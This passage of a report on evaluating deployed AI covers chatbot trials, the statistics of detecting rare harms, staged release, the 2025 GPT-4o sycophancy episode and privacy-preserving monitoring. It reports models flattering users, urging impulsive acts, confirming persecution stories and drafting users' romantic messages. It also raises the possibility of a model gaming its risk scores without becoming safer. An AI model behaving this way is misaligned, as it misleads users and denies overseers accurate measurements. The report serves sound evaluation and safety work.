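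The comparison of voice and text is stronger, but randomisation does not fully protect it. After adjusting for daily use, the researchers found that people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely than people assigned to text. However, the type of chatbot affected daily use, which averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user, but no keener than the average person with the engaging voice if judged by minutes alone. Comparing people with equal use means comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation was supposed to prevent.

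*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the UK AI Security Institute asked 2,302 people to have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Those who had discussed a personal problem were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than other advice. Their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation and about the same at follow-up.

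For about 6% to 8% of people, symptoms of depression or anxiety had become clearly worse by the follow-up. The rate was about the same in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that the advice was not the cause. Because both groups had talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether as many people would have got worse without one. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, so the results may not apply to an unfiltered chatbot or to people in crisis.

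In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for instance by joking or claiming to have feelings. They asked 2,028 people to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and 87% completed a survey a month later. The relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

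In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial than MIT's. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the flattery seems to have changed how people felt about their social lives without changing how much they socialised. The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure.

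### Taking AI away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial, which reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and asked them to give up AI assistants for either 1 or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

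The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person, without working noticeably less. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break, those who answered a further survey were still less lonely than the control group. This suggests that a chatbot can displace some human contact even when people use it for recipes and work and don't treat it as a friend.

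Loneliness did not fall more among people who had used AI for more minutes a day, a result one might expect if each extra minute did harm. It did fall more among people with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, but early users may also differ from later ones in other ways.

The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected a break to do them good. In addition, 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. One likely reason is that the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group earned only $5.71. If lonely people were especially likely to drop out of the two-week group, or contented people out of the one-day group, the trial would exaggerate the benefit. An analysis that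 gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out produced similar results, but it could only use characteristics that the researchers had measured.

Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. As in METR's second trial, this left out the people who value AI most, and giving it up might have affected them differently.

These trials of daily life compared AI use with different things:

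| Trial | What people were assigned to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Use ChatGPT by voice, or on set subjects | Using ChatGPT by text, or on any subject |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o | Discussing hobbies with GPT-4o |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talk to a relationship-seeking model for four weeks | A relationship-avoiding model, or a single conversation |
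| Ibrahim and colleagues | Talk to a flattering chatbot | A neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| Zhao and colleagues | Give up AI for 14 days | Giving up AI for one day |

The first two trials can show whether one kind of conversation is better than another, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The last trial comes closest to showing that for people who already use one. Its results may not apply to new users, because giving up a habit is not simply the reverse of starting it.

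### Control groups that use AI, users who adapt and models that go out of date

As AI spreads, researchers find it harder to keep it away from a control group. If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, a trial will measure

effect of using AI × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group).

A trial can understate the effect of an AI tool if people in the control group use similar tools. Suppose a meal planner lowers the share of people who have an accident by 10 percentage points. If 90% of the AI group use it, but 40% of the control group use a similar chatbot on their own, the trial will show a reduction of only 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5 points. At Penda, a software error briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult, but this affected only 45 visits. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. In METR's first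 trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. Researchers can measure such use and correct for it, but if nearly everyone in the control group uses AI, there is hardly any difference left to study. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues expect studies that take AI away to become more necessary.

People's use of a system also changes during a trial. Over the first Penda study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first notes set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before it flagged them. The second trial began four days after the first study ended. Unless that trial kept the same group assignments, many officers in its control group had recently used the tool and may have remembered what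 they had learned from it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

Short trials can be too favourable or too harsh, depending on how people adapt. Kirk and colleagues found that people at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale for engagement, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth conversation. A one-day trial would have exaggerated the appeal of the relationship-seeking models. At Penda, a one-month trial would have understated the effect on treatment errors, because the clinicians were still getting used to the alerts.

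Publication adds to the delay. The second Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and finished enrolling patients that July, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026. Luettgau and colleagues published results in November 2025 for a version from May 2024. A newer model might notice more problems in a patient's notes, but that won't help if clinical officers continue to ignore sound advice.

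AI Consult works with any suitable model, so Penda could keep the evidence up to date by continuing to randomly assign clinicians after a trial ends and comparing each new model with the last. Companies test changes on a share of their users in much the same way. But if every clinician had some version of the tool, these comparisons would not show whether patients did better than they would have without it.

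## Rare harms and the number of interactions needed

The second Penda trial followed more than 9,000 patients but was still too small to detect rare harms. Simple calculations show how the amount of evidence a field test needs depends on the rarity of the harm, and why the number of conversations alone can be misleading.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose 500 people each plan a dinner with a chatbot and nobody gets a dangerous recipe. The chatbot may be perfectly safe, or its failures may be rare enough for 500 sessions to miss. If each session has a probability p of harm and the sessions are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

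(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 sessions it gives 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true rate were higher than that, 500 harmless sessions in a row would have been less than 5% likely. But the bound still allows thousands of dangerous recipes once the chatbot is popular:

| Sessions, all without harm | 95% upper bound | Cases the bound allows in a million conversations |
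|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

The same formula gives the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once. For a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, that number is about 30 million. A replay of one million conversations, close to the scale of OpenAI's study, would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing at least one case.

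People may not notice a new problem from a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if that misbehaviour appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, their detection threshold was 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three alone would have given a threshold of 0.0004%.

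A test that finds no failures in either of two models also can't show which is safer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without extra security training, to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Each version typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made mistakes rarer.

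### Ten sessions each from fifty people

The rule of three assumes independent sessions, but one person's sessions tend to be alike because the person brings the same allergy, habits and turns of phrase each time. Suppose the result of each session has variance σ², and any two sessions by the same person have correlation ρ. The total over one person's m sessions then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

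The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. If 50 people hold ten sessions each, and ρ is 0.3 (an invented value), the design effect is

1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 500 sessions are worth about 135, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2.2%.

A field test with many interactions may still miss a harm that affects only certain people if it has too few participants. If 2% of people have a peanut allergy, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Having each participant hold a hundred sessions instead of ten would not change that. A group of 500 would almost certainly include someone with the allergy.

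### Comparing two groups

A randomised trial has to do more than observe a harm, because it has to show that the harm is more common in one group than in the other. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. To detect a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs

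7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 people per group.

This assumes that patients are independent. If each clinician sees 93 patients, roughly as at Penda, and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 92 × 0.01 = 1.92 and the trial needs about 20,700 people per group. The value of ρ is an assumption. If it were 0.05, the trial would need about 60,400 people per group.

Following more patients per clinician has limited benefit. With ρ at 0.01, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than 1/ρ = 100 independent patients, however many are followed. Recruiting more clinicians works better, but a group of 20,700 patients, at 93 per clinician, already requires more than 220 clinicians, while Penda's whole trial had 103.

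For rarer harms, the required sample sizes soon become impractical. Detecting a fall from 2 cases in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people per group, even without clustering.

### When most alarms are false

Conversations are cheaper to collect than patients, but someone has to find the harmful ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a grader checks 100,000 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless ones that it correctly passes, is 99.9%. On average, the result is:

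| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9 | 100 |
| **Passed** | 1 | 99,890 |

Only 9 of the 109 flags are correct, and the flagged rate is eleven times the true rate. A real change would also be hard to detect, because if the harm became twice as common, the number of flags would rise only from 109 to 118, which could easily happen by chance.

One remedy is calibration, which here means measuring the grader's errors on conversations that people have already labelled, then correcting for them:

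true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

= (0.00109 − 0.00100) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001.

This gives the right answer only because the false-alarm rate is exactly right. If the evaluators had put that rate at 0.0009 instead of 0.0010, their estimate would be twice the true rate, and at 0.0011 it would be negative. To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 10%, they would need around 100 false alarms, which would mean having people check about 100,000 harmless conversations.

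Having people review the flagged conversations takes much less work. Reading 109 conversations removes the false alarms and leaves the nine real cases. But it doesn't show how many cases the grader missed, and checking a sample of the rest helps little. If reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations that the grader passed and find nothing, then by the rule of three, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 missed cases. Evaluators can instead test the grader on a separate collection of known harmful conversations, although those may be more blatant than the ones it misses in practice.

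Reviewers also need enough information to decide whether a violation occurred. NIST's annotators answered "unable to determine" in 15% of their initial judgements about violations. With only nine real cases, two or three doubtful ones would noticeably change the estimate.

### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Even a perfect grader needs failures to count. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, evaluators would need about ten million runs, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate. A cheaper approach is to sample risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. The estimator is

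p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ).

Here f(zᵢ) is 1 if conversation zᵢ ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. P is how often that kind of conversation occurs in ordinary use, and Q is how often it occurs in the sample. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of a meal planner's conversations mention an allergy, and the planner suggests something unsafe in one in 200 of those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 that mention an allergy, and most such samples would include no failures. If evaluators instead make half the sample allergy conversations, they can expect 25 failures among those 5,000. Each counts for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

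25 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. Random sampling would have needed 500,000 conversations to produce as many failures.

The weakness is in the other half of the sample, the ordinary conversations. Each has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 5 to 25 in 100,000. Even if there are none, by the rule of three the failure rate among ordinary conversations could still be as high as 0.06%, more than ten times the overall estimate. Oversampling precisely measures the danger the evaluators had in mind, but here it provides only about half as much information about everything else as a random sample of the same size.

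A program can find some of the risky cases itself. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, looked at where a model failed, sampled more heavily there and repeated the process. Failures were often highly concentrated. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision, but the researchers had to leave out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in searches for inputs that trigger a particular output. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no trigger, so the estimate is zero.

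### Rare replies to a single prompt

Failures can also be rare because a model answers the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

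To estimate the rates of rare harms, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more common by reversing the changes that safety training made to a model's word choices, and pushing further in that direction. They then estimate the original rate by reweighting or by extending the trend. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was sometimes far off when a failure could take several forms, because the altered model did not always produce all of them.

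Both methods require access that outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. So does a third approach, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It needs no altered model, but it uses the original model's internal signals to concentrate on half-written replies that seem likely to end in failure.

A precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate among real users, who will word the request differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An overall rate therefore depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts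 by a fixed mathematical procedure, which lets them compare models without access to the models' internals. They caution that the resulting probabilities are reference measures and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

If a test is too small to contain the worst prompts, evaluators can try to extrapolate from the worst ones it does contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this that measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no sampled reply has shown the behaviour, because evaluators can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

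They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top one in 100 have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. As the prompts became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the forecast is:

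| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷ = 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸ = 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹·² = 6.5% |

Even if a test produces no harmful answers, developers could learn from it that a million prompts will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But a language model had written the prompts, and the small and large sets came from the same pool. Angell and colleagues later got accurate forecasts for unseen prompts too, but these were paraphrases from the same set of 309 requests, so they probably resembled the prompts already measured.

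Real prompts were harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low for all eleven models tested. In a separate analysis of broader sets of WildChat conversations, forecasts from 5,000 examples were too high on average for four of five scores. For the score most like the offensive-word one, forecasts were too low with 1,000 examples and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Because the errors went in both directions, a developer can't make the method safe by adding a fixed margin.

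Such errors occur partly because the forecast depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they rise, which is hard to judge from a small sample. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), a pilot with 2,000 prompts seemed to show that disturbing a model's inputs made extreme toxicity scores much more common relative to merely high ones. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller. The scoring software also distorted the estimate until Zhou rescaled the scores, because it capped them at 1 and the worst replies piled up just below that limit.

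Schwarzer and Niekum point out a more basic problem. The sample may lack a whole kind of prompt. They built a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the 44 ordinary prompts could not predict how well the optimised attacks would work. Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the model until its worst failures followed the line, which cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

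### When people start using the system differently

When use changes, evaluators can sometimes reweight their existing results instead of running a new test. Suppose the share of the meal planner's conversations that mention an allergy doubles from 1% to 2%. If evaluators recorded the failure rate for those conversations separately, they can update their overall estimate from 5 to 10 in 100,000. But reweighting cannot account for kinds of conversations that the old sample lacks entirely, such as orders for groceries.

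Extrapolation is more fragile because it concerns the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ enormously in their most dangerous prompts. Suppose a new kind of request makes up two in every million conversations. It would barely show up in a comparison of this month's conversations with last month's. Yet a million conversations would have about an 86% chance of including at least one, and it could be far more dangerous than anything the forecast allowed for.

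## Staged release, live monitoring and consent

Once a chatbot is public, its developer can see what people ask it, including requests that no test contained, but its mistakes also affect those people. Developers can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few users first and widening access as they gather evidence.

### Widening access in steps

Suppose a meal planner has a million users who each hold ten conversations a week, and a new version suggests something unsafe in one conversation in 2,000. The company might spend a week on each of these stages:

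| Stage | People with the new version | Unsafe suggestions expected | Signal to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 100 employees | 0.5 | Any unsafe suggestion |
| Limited preview | 1,000 invited users | 5 | More than one confirmed unsafe suggestion |
| Small share of users | 10,000 | 50 | A clearly higher rate than with the old version |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | A report of an allergic reaction, or a sudden rise in complaints |

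The employees would probably encounter no failures (a 61% chance, if failures are independent). The preview would almost certainly produce at least one, and stopping there would prevent thousands more. But somebody has to recognise an unsafe recipe among 10,000 conversations, and a user who doesn't know that satay contains peanuts won't report it.

Choosing the signals in advance helps, because people who have worked on a version for months can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad result. Watching many signals, however, makes false alarms more likely. If the company tracks 20 unrelated measures and stops whenever one looks worse at the usual 5% level, it will stop a harmless version 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). That may be acceptable in return for early warning of serious harm, since a false alarm delays the release by only a few days.

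Rolling back to the old version requires keeping it ready to run, and it doesn't undo what the new version has already done. For example, if the planner has ordered peanut oil, rolling back doesn't cancel the order.

### A/B tests

The small-share stage is most informative if the company picks the users at random and compares them with the rest. Companies call this comparison an A/B test. It is a randomised trial like those in clinics and workplaces, except that participants often don't know they are in one. An invited preview has no randomly assigned comparison group.

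Large services can run A/B tests big enough to detect tiny differences. Suppose each version handles 100,000 conversations, and users approve of 80% of them with the old version and 82% with the new one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100,000) = 0.0018,

or 0.18 percentage points. The difference is 11 times as large, so it is almost certainly real. Now suppose that the new version also encourages a dangerous plan in 50 of its conversations, and the old version in only 10. A company that measured only approval would release the worse version, and a bigger test would make it more confident in that decision.

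The same test could have revealed the danger. A grader that caught every case but also flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag about 110 conversations with the old version and 150 with the new one. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

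The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

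- Its offline tests, a form of model testing, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for its models' behaviour explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this was not yet part of the release process.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use.
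- Some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, mainly because users had liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI then spent two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The model went from a small test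 to all of these users in about two days, which left little time to learn anything from the stages in between.

No measurement showed that something was wrong with the model, and Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, blames the release on that gap. Expert testers did notice something, but their impressions carried less weight than the A/B test. The test had a serious flaw, because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures used to judge it. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, it will probably get high approval in a test, which is little evidence that the flattery is good for people.

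The test may also have been too short. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy praise at first and regret acting on it a month later. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattering chatbots slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives, an effect that a thumbs-up button would not have recorded.

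After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give early feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The commitment to act on testers' judgements addresses the failure most directly, because new sycophancy tests can't catch a different fault that nobody has thought to measure. This commitment will be hard to keep, though, because expert testers who often find new models slightly odd will sometimes block a good one.

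### Studying conversations while protecting privacy

To find faults that ratings miss, a developer has to examine conversations, but people tell chatbots things they would not tell the company's staff. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio that lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only a model-written description of each group that is large enough.

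This protects people but loses detail. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and warn that patterns found with the tool may not apply to other AI systems. The trade-off can hide rare harms. If a meal planner misreads the name of a regional peanut snack, the four people affected may be too few to form a group that an analyst can see.

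Group descriptions can also leak private information. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a description that puts someone's email address next to the topic of side effects from anxiety medication. Anyone who knows the address would learn something about that person's health. Fear of such leaks could stop people from asking for help. For published statistics, *CanaryBench* suggests considering differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that the figures reveal almost nothing about any one person.

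*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which detectors search the AI's replies for risk factors for psychological harm and never process the user's messages. This works when a reply is worrying regardless of what came before it. It would fail for the meal planner, because a satay recipe looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the message about the allergy.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also suggests validating detectors on artificial and public conversations, so that nobody has to read users' chats routinely. But it warns that a detector calibrated on one set of conversations may not be calibrated for another. This is a serious limitation for rare harms, because estimates are very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A company could ask some users for permission to review their flagged conversations, although those with the most to hide would probably refuse.

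### Two attempts to count harm in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it scripted romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and told users when to send them.

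The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, was a risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That is fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample, but a service with ten million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 such cases daily. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which can make harm more likely.

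These figures describe risk, and the share of risky conversations that ended badly is unknown because Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what a person did or valued. They did find some users who sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the same conversations.

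Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If Anthropic had judged Claude by user approval alone, it would have counted these conversations as successes, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Replacing users with an automated judge may not solve the problem, because a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering ones.

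Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The evidence comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend could reflect a change in who gives ratings or in how much people trust AI. New Claude models came out around the same time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to them.

Evidence from outside company logs is much thinner. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to estimate how many conversations a year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who seek support. It uses a language model to search two public collections of reported incidents. The search found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in a larger collection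 run by the OECD. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports that combined several stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as a case. The 12 reports for 2025 in the AI Incident Database imply between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, presumably because at least one gives an estimate for a large group of users. The increase since 2024 is also hard to interpret, since incidents usually enter such collections through the news, and journalists may have become more interested in the subject. The individual cases are best read as a minimum, and they show that such harm occurs but not how often, because nobody knows how many people asked a chatbot for support and came to no harm.

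### What logs leave out

A meal planner's conversation log ends when the user closes the app, so it may contain a bad recipe but no record of whether anyone cooked it. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues also had to analyse each conversation separately, so they could not track gradual changes in a person's beliefs over, say, 50 chats.

People who leave disappear from later logs, which can make a product seem to improve as it drives them away. Suppose 900 users rate it 8 out of 10 and 100 rate it 2, for an average of 7.4. If 80 of the unhappy users leave and nobody else changes their mind, the average rises to

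(900 × 8 + 20 × 2) / 920 = 7.9.

An A/B test can correct for this if the company keeps counting everyone it assigned to each version and contacts those who stopped using it. Even then, someone who stopped because of a serious allergic reaction may not answer.

A chatbot can harm people who never use it. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude labelled someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised the user what to do about the relationship. The person labelled had no chance to object, and if the user ends the relationship, the conversation log may not show it.

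Logs of a model's use may not belong to the company that made it. Rao and colleagues note that developers often don't know how other companies' products use their models unless those companies share what they observe. Similarly, employers often don't know how staff use AI through personal accounts.

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for NIST, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, according to whether it checks that a system:

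- still works as intended
- runs reliably on its infrastructure
- serves the people who use it well and is transparent to them
- resists attack and misuse
- complies with the law
- has good effects on society at large.

Effects on users made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these effects. The comparison is rough, since it depends on who attended and which papers the team chose.

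Participants also complained that they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had no clear plan for responding when monitoring revealed something odd. The last complaint matters most for staged release, where a warning is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. The report catalogues such problems but sets no thresholds for halting a release. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that independent checks should continue after release, because a single check goes out of date as the system changes.

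### Duties to the people being tested

Anyone who tests a new treatment on patients normally has to explain it, ask for their agreement and let them withdraw. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on companies that test certain AI systems on people before putting them on the market. *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

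A company may want to test a system for ranking job applicants that is built on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine such a system with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and the company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for compliance, even if the model's developer tells it little about how the model works.

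Articles 60 and 61, in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, would require the company to do the following:

1. It writes a testing plan and submits it to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The company also registers the test.
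2. It tells applicants about the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience and their rights. They must consent freely beforehand and receive a dated copy of their consent.
3. It lets applicants withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. They can have their personal data deleted.
4. It makes sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's rankings, and that qualified staff oversee the test.
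5. It gives appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.
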